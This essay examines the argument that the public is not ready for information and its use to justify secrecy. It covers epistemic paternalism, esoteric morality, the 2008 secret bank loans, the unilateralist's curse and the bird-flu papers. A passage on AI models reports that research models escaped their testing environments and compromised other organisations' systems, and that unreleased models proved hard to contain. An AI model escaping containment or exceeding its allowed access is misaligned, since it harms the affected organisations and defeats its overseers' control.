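# The belief that the public is not ready for full information, and its use to justify secrecy in government and technology

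## What it means to withhold information because the public is not ready

Governments, companies and scientists sometimes keep information from the public on the ground that the public is not ready for it, because people would panic, misunderstand it or react in some other harmful way. This differs from keeping secrets from an enemy, as when an agency hides a weapon design for fear of what a hostile state would build with it. The Soviet security service, the KGB, was worried about public panic in September 1982, after an accident in a reactor at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, released radioactive steam over the ground near the plant. In its *Informational Message for 14 September 1982* (1982), the KGB assured the Ukrainian party leadership that radiation had returned to the permitted level by evening, and that it was running operations against "panic, provocative rumors and other negative incidents".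 News of the accident would have been little help to an enemy's engineers, and the people the KGB wanted to keep calm lived near the plant. Rappler (2021) reported that Ukraine's present-day security service regards the episode as a cover-up.

### Four reasons for keeping something back

Withholders have four main reasons, and the plainest way to tell them apart is to ask whose conduct the withholder fears.

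The danger may come from a third party who would use the information, or a tool, to hurt someone. This is the hazard argument, and it doesn't depend on a low opinion of the public. It holds even if only one reader in a million would build a weapon from a published design and all the others would read it calmly. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets rules for classifying US national security information, relies heavily on this reason. Its eight categories of information that officials may classify include weapons systems, intelligence methods, weaknesses in infrastructure and the production of weapons of mass destruction, but none of the eight is the public's state of mind.

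People who argue that the public is not ready for certain information expect harm to come from how the public would react to it. People might flee when they should stay indoors, refuse a treatment, or end up with beliefs less accurate than the ones they had before. Such harm requires neither malice nor irrationality. Depositors who hear that a bank is short of cash may understand the news correctly and still cause the bank to fail by withdrawing their money.

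When secrecy is aimed at rivals, the public is kept uninformed only as a side effect. A firm that guards its production methods would often be happy to tell its customers everything if its competitors wouldn't find out. States guard a technical lead in much the same way.

Finally, people may withhold information to protect themselves, because disclosure would reveal an error, a crime or a waste of money that someone would have to answer for. The Obama order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition, presumably because officials are tempted to do so. The order covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls, so it does not apply to a company's own test results.

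The popular term "information hazard" covers all four of these reasons, so calling a document an information hazard explains very little about why it should stay secret. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defined the term as a risk from spreading true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". His typology includes enemies who grow stronger through what they learn, as well as competitors, psychological reactions and embarrassment. Bostrom was explicit that he was cataloguing harms without weighing them against the benefits of information.

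A decision to withhold information can rest on several reasons at once. A laboratory that does not publish how its newest system works keeps the method from both criminals and competitors, and an outsider cannot tell from its silence which it had in mind. The stated reason may also not be the real one. In an article on secrecy policy under Obama, Aftergood (2011) described how this can happen without anyone lying. He argued that the principles behind US classification are too broad to determine clearly whether a given topic should be classified, and that "bureaucratic self-interest and public controversy" help settle the question.

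Even after a secret comes out, accounts of why it was kept can conflict. In 2011, Japan's government held back forecasts of the fallout from the Fukushima nuclear accident. An adviser to the prime minister said, "We wanted to avoid creating a panic" (Hiroshima Peace Media Center). *Japan Held Nuclear Data, Leaving Evacuees in Peril* (Onishi and Fackler, 2011) instead describes bureaucrats avoiding responsibility and criticism, and politicians apparently afraid of having to widen the evacuation zone. Both accounts may be true, perhaps of different people, but fear of panic is the more presentable motive because it makes withholding the forecasts look like concern for the public.

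### Epistemic paternalism

Philosophers have studied a close relative of the readiness argument under the name of epistemic paternalism: interfering with what people can find out, without consulting them, for their own good as knowers. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) The stock example is a judge who keeps a defendant's criminal record from the jury so that it will not bias them. Croce (2018), in *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority*, sets out three conditions, taken from the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij:

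- The practice interferes with people's freedom to conduct an inquiry in whatever way they see fit.
- Whoever interferes does so without consulting them on whether to interfere in that way.
- The purpose is to make them epistemically better off, for instance with more true beliefs or fewer false ones.

Each condition is necessary, and together they are sufficient. The last concerns purpose, so a judge who meant to help the jury has still acted paternalistically if the ruling leaves jurors more confused, though perhaps without justification. The conditions can be met whether or not the people concerned would have objected, as long as nobody asked them or somebody knew their answer and ignored it.

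Other philosophers have adjusted the definition. In *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, Jackson replaces lack of consultation with lack of consent, because it still seems paternalistic to consult someone, hear them refuse and go ahead anyway. Jackson also requires the interference to be intentional and significant. Otherwise, minor or accidental interference, such as a neighbour's chatter, might count as paternalism.

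*Epistemic Paternalism* (Bernal and Axtell, 2020), a collection of essays, also distinguishes interference that people accept from interference they do not know about. People who agree to serve on a jury accept that the court will keep certain things from them. The residents around Chernobyl did not know that anyone was interfering, who had designed the interference, or for what purpose.

Official secrecy often fits the definition only loosely. It interferes with people's inquiry without their being consulted, but its purpose is usually something other than improving their knowledge. The KGB's operations in 1982, for example, were meant to maintain public order. They left residents knowing less, and nothing in the message suggests that anyone was trying to improve residents' understanding.

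Jackson raises a similar doubt about the standard examples. A judge who hides a criminal record from the jury cares mainly that the guilty go to prison and the innocent go free, and would probably accept the jury having false beliefs if they served that end better. Jackson concludes that if the motive must be purely epistemic, there are hardly any real cases outside the teaching of abstract subjects. Allowing mixed motives makes the definition differ from the way most of the literature uses it.

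Withholding information for fear that the public will misunderstand it can still be epistemic paternalism in the strict sense. Suppose a ministry holds back a raw radiation reading because most people would mistake a harmless figure for a deadly one. Publishing the figure without explanation would leave them with a less accurate picture than silence does, and the ministry wants to keep them from forming a false belief. Withholding information for fear of panic is ordinary paternalism when the aim is to spare people injury from their own reaction, but it is hardly paternalism at all when the aim is to keep the roads clear or the government in office.

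Lee Basham, a contributor to the Bernal and Axtell collection, uses the broader term "political epistemic paternalism" to describe how those in power control public knowledge, and argues that democracy does not effectively constrain it. His criticism is about power and would hold even if those in power meant well.

### The tool and the knowledge about it

Someone can withhold a tool, such as a weapon, a pathogen or an artificial intelligence (AI) model, while disclosing that it exists, what it can do and how it has failed. They can also release the tool and withhold those facts.

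An AI model is essentially its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. A developer can keep the weights private while letting the public use the model over the internet, so a model can be partly released. In early 2019, OpenAI withheld the full weights of its text generator GPT-2 but published a paper on what the model could do.

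The strongest models of late 2026 are in a similar position. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future top models for internal use instead of releasing them to the public. The existence of these models and some of their results are publicly known. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

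A company can also release a technology to the public before it releases information about its safety. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before it published information about the safety tests, although it had promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports on significant new public models.

Failures may be the hardest thing for outsiders to learn about. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in *Science*, Holz discusses disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got out of their intended testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but writes that nobody outside them had any way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

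A reason for withholding a tool does not automatically justify withholding facts about it. Mills's sources said that the unreleased models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. That is a reason to keep the models off the market, but not to keep the test results secret, just as a drug's failure in trials is a reason not to sell it but not a reason to hide the trials. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If that is right, people who will never use the model still have a stake in knowing about it.

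Tools and knowledge can be hard to separate, though. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, in which a general idea is enough to guide a well-prepared developer. Sometimes merely showing that something can be built, such as a nuclear bomb, makes it more likely that someone else will succeed in building it. He also describes attention hazards, which arise when someone points out one especially potent possibility among many that are already public.

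On this account, even announcing that a model exists reveals some information. Disclosures differ greatly in how much they help an attacker, who would gain far more from a list of software flaws than from learning that a model can find them. Silence is also risky because, as Bostrom warns, an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable.

### The readiness argument in premises

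People who say that the public is not ready seldom spell the argument out. In full it needs five premises:

1. Disclosure would cause a reaction, R, in the audience.
2. R would be worse than leaving the audience in ignorance.
3. No partial or delayed disclosure would avoid R.
4. The withholder is fit to judge these matters.
5. The audience will become ready, and the withholder will recognise it when it does.

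The conclusion is that the withholder should keep the information back until the public is ready. The main positions on secrecy differ over these premises. Defenders of paternalism think something like these premises is true in particular settings, such as courtrooms. Advocates of openness tend to doubt that the public would react as predicted, or that the person making the prediction is fit to make it. Others accept that some secrets are justified and object only to letting the withholder be the sole judge. The hazard argument does not depend on how the general public would react, so evidence that people take bad news calmly would not change the case for hiding a weapon design.

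Premise 1 is a prediction about behaviour, and it can be right or wrong only if R is something definite, such as cars blocking a road that ambulances need. "Panic" is too vague. The Obama order requires comparable precision for national security secrets: the official who classifies a document must be able to "identify or describe" the damage that disclosure would do. Withholding information also prevents anyone from testing the prediction about how the public would react, so a mistaken prediction can last for decades.

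The comparison in premise 2 is easy to rig by counting the harms of disclosure and leaving out the harms of ignorance. The people harmed by ignorance are often not the ones withholding the information. Onishi and Fackler reported that evacuees from Fukushima at Tsushima were cooking rice with water from a mountain stream, unaware that the wind was blowing from the plant towards them.

Premise 3 is a strong claim because it rules out every compromise. Compromise is routine under US classification rules. An official who classifies a document has to set a date or event for its release, by default within 10 years and ordinarily within 25. When only a small part of a document is sensitive, the official should where practicable move that part to a classified addendum so that the rest can circulate. If these compromises can work for military secrets, someone who withholds information only for fear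 of causing alarm needs to explain why they would not work in that case too. Delay is a poor compromise for warnings, however, since a fallout forecast released a month late is of little use to residents.

Premise 4 requires someone who is fit to judge, and Croce's paper is about who that is. The philosopher Alvin Goldman had held that epistemic paternalism is justified only if we have grounds for thinking that the person who interferes is an expert. Croce replies that experts advance their field by answering its open questions, while an interferer has to judge what would benefit the people affected, which calls for different intellectual virtues. For example, a reactor physicist can say what dose a town received, but knowing physics doesn't equip them to judge whether the townspeople would take the news badly. Fitness presumably also requires some independence from the outcome, which an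 agency that caused an accident lacks.

Premise 5 gets the least attention and may be the weakest. The Obama order prohibits indefinite classification. The readiness argument has no such limit, so someone who never checks whether the public is ready can withhold the information forever. It is also hard to see how people would become ready for something nobody tells them about. If a partial account would prepare them, premise 3 is false and the withholder ought to give them that account.

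The premise is easier to defend when being ready means having equipment, such as buses for an evacuation or a repair for a software flaw. These arrive at a definite time, and an outsider can check whether they have. But being unready in this way can also be a reason to tell people, since they cannot prepare for a danger they have not heard of. Transformer used the premise this way. It cited companies' warnings that AI was close to helping non-experts make biological weapons, added that "the world isn't ready", and then complained that the companies were publishing less.

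## The case for shielding people from some information

One of the oldest defences of keeping the truth from people is in Plato's *Republic*. Socrates argues that lies can be useful in the way a drug is, so only the city's rulers, who know how to use them, should handle them. He later proposes a "noble lie", in which the rulers would teach citizens that they all grew in the earth, and that a god mixed gold into the souls of those fit to rule, silver into their helpers' and iron or bronze into everyone else's. Citizens who believed this would care for the city and accept their place in it.

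Plato's myth goes further than the readiness argument, because his rulers plant a false belief instead of only withholding the truth, as a cautious official would. Later defenders of secrecy mostly dropped the myth but kept the comparison with doctors and the idea that the value of a truth depends on who hears it.

### Sidgwick's secret exceptions

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. They support rules such as truthfulness because people are generally better off when everyone follows them, but a single breach may do more good than harm if nobody copies it. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick worked out the implications of such exceptions in *The Methods of Ethics*.

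Symbols make Sidgwick's reasoning easier to follow, though he did not use them. Suppose breaking a rule brings a benefit B but does harm H if people find out, because their respect for the rule weakens. If the chance that they find out is q, the breach does more good than harm when B is greater than q × H. An act with H larger than B is therefore wrong if done openly, when q equals 1, but may be right if done in secret, when q is lower.

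Sidgwick accepted this. He held that it may be right to do something and recommend it privately even when it would be wrong to advocate it openly, and that it may be right to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. He thought that if someone can count on perfect secrecy, it may even be right to do what they should not recommend in private. He called these conclusions paradoxical and added that the opinion that secrecy can make an action right "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

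He also thought such cases were rare. A person who lies for the general good relies on everybody else's conviction that lying is wrong, and can seldom be sure the lie won't weaken it. Sidgwick observed that when a profession or social group relaxes a moral rule for itself, it usually does so for its members' convenience. This is a serious problem for official secrecy, because the official who estimates B, H and q is often the one who would suffer from disclosure.

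Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick's doctrine, which they call "esoteric morality", in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). In an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, reprinted as *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Singer accepted an example about charitable giving. People who hear that they must give away everything they can spare may give up on ethics altogether, so recommending 10 per cent of income might raise more money. Anyone who asked why the figure was not higher would get a straight answer. The secrecy in this example is very mild, and a ministry that followed the same rule could hide little.

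The philosopher Bernard Williams attacked the doctrine as "Government House utilitarianism". He had in mind colonial administrators who teach the local people simple rules and quietly exempt themselves. Singer replies that the colonial attitude is objectionable but that the view doesn't require it. When people learn that someone has broken a good rule, the knowledge can do damage no matter who broke it, even if that person thinks highly of everyone else.

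Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, thinks consequentialists can answer the charge of elitism by agreeing that elitism and deception are usually wrong but allowing exceptions. Cholbi's own objection is that a moral theory requires people to bear burdens for the sake of others, and whether those burdens are acceptable is partly for the people who bear them to judge. So a theory can't be justified to those who are not supposed to know it. In *Publicity in morality* (2010), a reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, Brad Hooker accepts a related requirement, that moral rules must be suitable for being widely known. This is close to the publicity test of whether the people who adopt a policy could openly defend it.

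Singer's reply to Williams works better for private individuals than for governments. A government already has power over the people it keeps uninformed, and its officials can overrate their own judgement even if they don't believe they are superior to the public. The historical record doesn't help Singer much. When Walker asked for a noble lie that had worked, Singer was sure that some existed but couldn't name one offhand. He cited the invasion of Iraq as one that had gone badly wrong. Walker pointed out that successful lies may never come to light, so the known cases probably overstate how often such lies fail.

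### The judge and the jury

A better example for defenders is the judge who keeps a defendant's criminal record from the jury. Alvin Goldman made it the central case of "Epistemic Paternalism" (1991), the article that started the current debate. Goldman argued that although people ought to base their beliefs on all the evidence they have, those who control evidence need not always share all of it, because jurors who would give the record too much weight may judge the case more accurately without it.

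This argument works only when people would misjudge a fact so badly that they would do better without it. Suppose that the other evidence in a trial leaves guilt and innocence equally likely, and that an old conviction, properly weighed, should double the odds of guilt. The correct probability of guilt is then about 67 per cent. A juror who never hears of the conviction stays at 50 per cent, which is closer to the correct figure than the 91 per cent reached by a juror who hears of it and multiplies the odds by ten. But if the informed juror only multiplies the odds by four, the result is 80 per cent, which is closer than 50.

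American law shields jurors from some information. Wittlin (2023) notes in *Binding Hercules* that Rule 403 of the federal rules of evidence lets courts exclude evidence because of a danger of "misleading the jury", and that the rules arose partly from concern about jurors' capacity to decide. Goldman applied the idea well beyond trials. According to Jackson, his examples include health classes that do not give equal time to drug pushers, limits on deceptive advertising, and decisions about what the news media cover.

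Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who defended epistemic paternalism in a 2013 book, argued that an interference is justified if it meets two conditions. The first puts the burden of proof on whoever interferes, who needs good evidence that the people affected will end up with a better grasp of the truth. The second, the "alignment condition", requires that any reasons unrelated to knowledge also favour the interference, or at least not count against it.

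Bullock's *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* quotes a passage in which Ahlstrom-Vij imagines a government that uses complete control over schools and news media to remove everything misleading from public view. He grants that this might greatly improve what citizens know, but says we might still have very strong reasons to hesitate. One could handle such a case by balancing gains in knowledge against other goods, but he thinks it is often unclear how to do so.

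Bullock argues that the alignment condition can never be met when someone interferes with a competent adult for that adult's own good. Competent adults have a claim to decide whether others interfere with them, which Bullock calls personal sovereignty, and this claim always counts against interfering. The reasons for and against interfering would therefore still have to be balanced.

Bullock then asks why better knowledge is worth imposing on anyone, and finds both of the obvious answers unsatisfactory:

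- If knowledge matters because it makes people's lives go better, epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism. It would then sometimes permit leaving people *less* well informed, for example by exaggerating the dangers of drugs, if this made their lives go better.
- If knowledge matters for its own sake, it seems too weak a reason. Suppose someone plays physics lectures to you while you sleep, and you learn quantum mechanics, in which you have no interest. You could fairly complain, even though you now know more.

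The jury case mostly withstands this argument, but for a reason that does not support the wider theory. Personal sovereignty covers decisions that mainly affect the person making them, and a verdict mainly affects the defendant. Jurors therefore have little claim to choose the evidence on which they decide someone else's freedom. The judge is justified in withholding evidence more because it is fair to the defendant than because it benefits the jurors.

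Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, argues that it is also hard to know whether interfering will help, because facts combine with other facts. Suppose I hide a clue from you because I expect it to make you suspect the wrong person of murder. Combined with something that you know and I don't, the same clue might have exposed a fraud. I have then protected one of your beliefs and damaged another without noticing. To avoid this, I would have to know a great deal about what you already believe and about every subject the clue might bear on. Hardly anyone knows that much when a question spans many sciences, as climate policy does.

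Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, adds that people's questions change as they learn. Someone who hides an unreliable history of the Vietnam War from a library visitor may remove the book that would have led the visitor to a better question. They could find out by asking the visitor, but then the help would no longer be paternalistic.

Both philosophers accept shielding jurors from some information, because jurors answer a narrow question set in advance. Joshi adds that a false belief about a side issue matters little compared with a correct verdict, and that jurors can look up whatever they like after the trial. Simpson also worries that if a state builds a system for controlling information, people who want to abuse it will try to take it over.

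The courtroom has other safeguards that official secrets often lack. The rules of evidence are public, and jurors can know that the court keeps some things from them. Lawyers for both sides can see the disputed evidence and argue about it, and a higher court can overturn the judge's ruling. The judge normally has nothing to gain from the verdict. These checks help justify withholding evidence from jurors, so the jury is a weak precedent for a secret that nobody outside the institution keeping it knows about.

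Even here, the prediction about jurors is open to dispute. In most legal systems in the developed world, the people deciding a case routinely learn about the defendant's past convictions. American courts often apply the rules of evidence more loosely when a judge sits without a jury, because they assume judges are less easily misled. That may be true, but one would expect judges to believe it even if it were not.

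### Openness that misleads

In 2018 the philosopher Stephen John applied similar reasoning to science. People often decide whether to trust scientists by asking whether those scientists behave as good scientists should. If their idea of good scientific behavior is wrong, learning how a laboratory works can make them distrust sound results. Someone who imagines that scientists simply read facts off instruments may be shocked to learn that they choose between data sets and argue about how to draw a graph.

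John's main example is the emails that hackers took in 2009 from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. Critics treated the researchers' working conversations as proof of fraud, although later inquiries found none. John concluded that scientists have no general duty to be open about how they work. The public may form more accurate beliefs about the climate if it hears only the scientists' conclusion than if it hears everything.

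One of the most respectable forms of the readiness argument assumes only that people hold a mistaken background belief, not that they are stupid or will panic. Grill and Hansson (2005) describe a simple case in *Epistemic paternalism in public health*. Some people think that anything exposed to radiation gives off radiation itself. If they hear, truthfully, that a producer has irradiated a spice, they will wrongly conclude that the spice is radioactive.

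Grill and Hansson still reject secrecy as the remedy. Misconceptions are so numerous and so hard to predict that officials would have to withhold an enormous amount of information to prevent them. People who suspect officials are hiding something also tend to assume the worst: "if they don't tell us, it must be important". Grill and Hansson would instead teach people how radiation works and attach an explanation to the news about the spice.

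Bill Durodié, a critic of a European plan to put test data on chemicals online, argued that a stream of uncertain warnings makes people anxious and turns them against innovation. In their reply, Grill and Hansson accepted for the sake of argument that only consequences matter, because a simple appeal to a right to know would have made their task too easy. They still found a strong case against withholding uncertain information about health risks.

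Part of their answer is to distinguish telling people something from letting them find it. If the tap water is undrinkable, the authorities must warn everyone who drinks it. A small rise in some contaminant, still far below the level of concern, may need no announcement, but people who look for the figure should be able to find it. This option addresses many fears about "bombarding" the public, and it is often available to officials who say they can only choose between alarm and silence.

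John could rightly answer that education takes years, while voters have to decide about the climate now. But hiding how science works does nothing to correct the public's false picture of it, so the same excuse for hiding it will still be available next year. Scientists also can't count on keeping it secret. A review of the Climatic Research Unit's leaked emails defended the honesty of its scientists but criticised them for not being open enough.

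### Therapeutic privilege

Doctors have a narrower exception, called therapeutic privilege, which lets them withhold a diagnosis, a prognosis or a fact about treatment when telling the patient would itself do harm. In *Unjust silence*, Kropf (2026) defines it as deliberately withholding medically relevant information, typically to prevent serious physical or psychological harm.

Information can harm patients. Bullock describes the "nocebo" effect, in which telling patients about a drug's possible side effects causes those side effects. The harm is definite, affects an identifiable person, and can occur even when the patient understands the information correctly. Few uses of the readiness argument involve a harm this concrete.

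The law gives doctors little room to withhold information from patients. Kropf writes that patients' rights rules often impose strong duties of disclosure and make exceptions only for serious and imminent harm. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court allowed doctors to withhold information they reasonably believe would seriously damage the patient's health. It also ruled that doctors may not use this exception to stop a patient from making a choice the doctors consider unwise.

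This limit also matters outside medicine. Officials may fear that people will refuse a vaccine or vote against a power station, but an English or Scottish doctor who was similarly worried about a patient's choice would still have to tell the patient. An official who fears that a warning will cause a fatal crush at a stadium exit has a reason closer to the one that allows a doctor to withhold information.

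Ethicists disagree about whether even the narrow version is defensible. Some of the writers Kropf discusses accept it in emergencies, or for patients who can't give consent. Others say it always disregards a competent person's right to decide. Kropf makes no blanket judgement but says both sides tend to overlook the problem of predicting how a particular patient will take the news. A doctor who barely knows the patient can only guess, and prejudice can shape that guess, for instance about what old people can cope with. Patients whose knowledge of themselves nobody takes seriously have little chance to correct it.

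Surveys of doctors and trials of disclosure can test such predictions. But unlike a doctor, who can ask each patient how much they want to know, a government can't examine millions of people one by one, and it usually has its own interests in what they find out. The comparison between rulers and doctors, which goes back to Plato, leaves out these differences.

### The secret bank loans of 2008

The Bank of England's emergency lending in 2008 is one of the best modern cases for secrecy. Banks lend money for years and borrow much of it for days or weeks, so a run by depositors and lenders can bring down even a sound bank. An emergency loan replaces the money they pull out. But if others hear of the loan, they will conclude that the bank is in trouble, and the run that follows may be bigger than the one the loan was meant to stop.

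Something similar had happened in Britain a year earlier. On the evening of 13 September 2007, the BBC reported that the mortgage lender Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Queues formed outside its branches the next morning and faded only after the government promised on 17 September to guarantee deposits.

In October 2008, after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Bank of England began lending secretly to two of Britain's largest banks, HBOS and the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS). Lending to RBS peaked at £36.6 billion on 17 October, and lending to HBOS peaked at £25.4 billion on 13 November. RBS had repaid everything by mid-December and HBOS by mid-January 2009. The Treasury and the financial regulator knew about the loans. Parliament and the public learned of them on 24 November 2009, when the Bank disclosed them to a parliamentary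 committee.

This fits the readiness argument unusually well. The feared reaction was specific and had a recent precedent. The need for secrecy also had a natural end, although the Bank waited ten months after the last repayment before it said anything. The general policy was also public. Mervyn King, the Bank's governor, had told members of Parliament in September 2007 that he would have preferred to help Northern Rock covertly. As with jurors, people could know that such secrets might exist without knowing about this one.

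The case is weaker on whether secrecy was necessary. A public guarantee had calmed Northern Rock's depositors, and in October 2008 the government openly announced a huge rescue of the banks, including new capital for RBS, days before the secret loans to RBS reached their peak. Nobody can now say how much extra alarm disclosing the loans would have caused. But a guarantee for savers might not have stopped the big financial lenders from withdrawing their money, and it would have been reckless to test that in that week.

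The secrecy harmed Lloyds TSB's shareholders. On 19 November 2008, six days after HBOS's emergency borrowing peaked, they voted to take HBOS over without having been told about the loans. The need to keep depositors from panicking did not by itself settle what was owed to investors who were about to buy the bank, but telling them would have meant telling everyone.

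## The case for withholding what others could misuse

The hazard argument for secrecy is about the rare person who would misuse information, such as a reader who would make a nerve agent if the government published the recipe. The Bank of England, by contrast, kept its 2008 loans secret because it feared what ordinary lenders and depositors would do if they heard about them.

### Why a few people are enough

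Suppose a million people read the recipe, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being willing and able to use it. The chance that they include at least one such person is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If only a thousand people read it, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. Neither figure depends on how mature the other readers are.

The calculation leaves out what an attacker could learn elsewhere. Withholding the recipe prevents harm only if would-be poisoners can't get the same help from a library, another laboratory or their own experiments. AI companies call this extra help "uplift", which Anthropic describes as help towards causing serious harm that malicious people couldn't have got from other sources, such as a search engine. The benefit of withholding is therefore the reduction in the chance of an attack, multiplied by the damage an attack would do.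 That benefit has to be weighed against what the honest readers lose.

Bostrom, whose catalogue of information hazards extends well beyond weapons, notes that a publisher may not be able to foresee the danger. The genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 flu virus, which he says may have killed more than 50 million people, are already public, while machines that build DNA to order keep improving. He also lists milder responses than secrecy. People can tolerate the risk, since ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. They can also put less effort into discovering certain things or, when partial information is dangerous, release the rest. He warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

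Someone who is unsure whether to publish may still have a reason to wait. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues observe in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that nobody can take back information after releasing it, but a laboratory that withholds it this year can publish next year. Waiting can do harm that later publication doesn't undo, such as delaying a vaccine developer's work by a year. Wasil and colleagues accept that secrecy can also shut out researchers who would have found a system's faults.

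### The unilateralist's curse

Several people often hold the same dangerous information, and any one of them can release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that such information will then get released more often than it should, even if all of them want only what is best for everyone.

In their model, each person estimates the value of publishing and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1, so publishing would be a mistake, and each estimate contains a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person then publishes only if they overestimate the value by more than 1, which has a probability p of about 16 per cent. If there are N people and their errors are independent, the chance that they all hold back is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one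 publishes is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| People able to publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The problem in the model is that the most optimistic person decides for everyone, even though nobody is reckless or biased. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their reasoning or defer to the group. In the example above, a majority vote among five people would cut the chance of a mistaken publication from 58 per cent to about 3 per cent. People who can't talk to each other can still each ask what they would believe if they turned out to be the only one in favour. In a version of the model where the value of publishing is uncertain beforehand, four people who reason this way should each publish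 only if they estimate its value at more than 1, instead of more than 0.

The curse also works in reverse when publication needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic person then decides. If each of five reviewers can veto a paper whose true value is +1, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will wrongly block it. Giving more people a veto is therefore not automatically the cautious choice.

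Daniel Ellsberg is an awkward case for this theory. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of US decisions in Vietnam, though most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the leaks that turned out well and forget the others, and that a fair vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the papers published. I think the second reply is more important, but it is hard to act on, because the holder of a secret can't ask outsiders about it without revealing it. The errors of people inside one institution are also not independent. If they share training, loyalties and bosses, a vote among them may only confirm a mistake they all make.

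An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, complains that people bring up the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from acting. Another, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that the curse does not afflict every agent, because those who know they can be wrong can allow for it. Both are fair warnings against using the model as a general case for obedience. The model applies best when the information is technical, the harm would be hard to undo, and those who hold the information have nothing of their own to hide.

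### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories made H5N1 bird flu easier to catch. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have had it, but people rarely passed it to one another. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam engineered a few mutations into the virus, then passed it from one ferret to the next, because ferrets catch flu much as humans do. After ten rounds it could travel through the air between cages. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison got a similar result with a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 swine flu virus. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

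The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Scientists with a good reason to see those details would get them privately.

Nobody managed to build a system for sharing the details privately. At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva in February 2012, experts concluded that private sharing wasn't practical and that full publication after a delay would be better. In March the US board read revised versions of the papers and reversed its position, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with the mutations included.

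The feared harm was worth taking seriously, though nobody could say how large it was. None of the ferrets that caught either virus through the air died, and nobody knows whether the viruses would spread between people. The board's critics pointed out that the details could also help protect people, since laboratories that monitor bird flu could look for the same mutations in wild strains.

Withholding probably did little to reduce the danger. The cut-down versions never appeared, so the dispute only delayed the details by about half a year. By then Fouchier had described the work at a conference, and the dispute had drawn newspaper coverage around the world. In Bostrom's terms, the board was trying to contain a data hazard after the idea hazard had already spread, because every competent virologist now knew that a few mutations might be enough. No known attack has drawn on the papers, but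 such attacks are so rare that this is weak evidence for either side.

Cutting details from the papers could not have prevented an accidental escape from a laboratory, which some critics feared more than terrorism. Flu researchers paused this kind of experiment in January 2012, at first for 60 days and eventually for a year. Such a pause reduces both dangers, but only if it comes before someone makes the virus. Microbiologists paused early enough in 1974, when they postponed some experiments combining DNA from different organisms until they had agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

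### Software flaws

Computer security has a more settled practice, called coordinated disclosure. A flaw in a popular program can let one attacker into millions of machines, so the harm is not in doubt. Whoever finds the flaw reports it privately to the program's maker, keeps the details secret so that attackers cannot use them before there is a patch, and publishes them once the maker releases one.

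Finders usually set a deadline as well, because a company that faces no publicity may delay the repair and leave users exposed. The CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Google's Project Zero team allows 90 days. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in a 2010 paper that disclosure made a software company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

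The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and, instead of reporting it, built a hacking tool to exploit it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used the tool to infect hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had not installed the patch, including many in British hospitals.

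Withholding the flaw had worked only while the NSA could keep it from thieves, and during that time nobody could repair it. WannaCry also showed that a flaw can remain dangerous after a patch comes out. Project Zero now usually waits another 30 days after a prompt fix before publishing the technical details, so that people have time to install the fix.

### GPT-2

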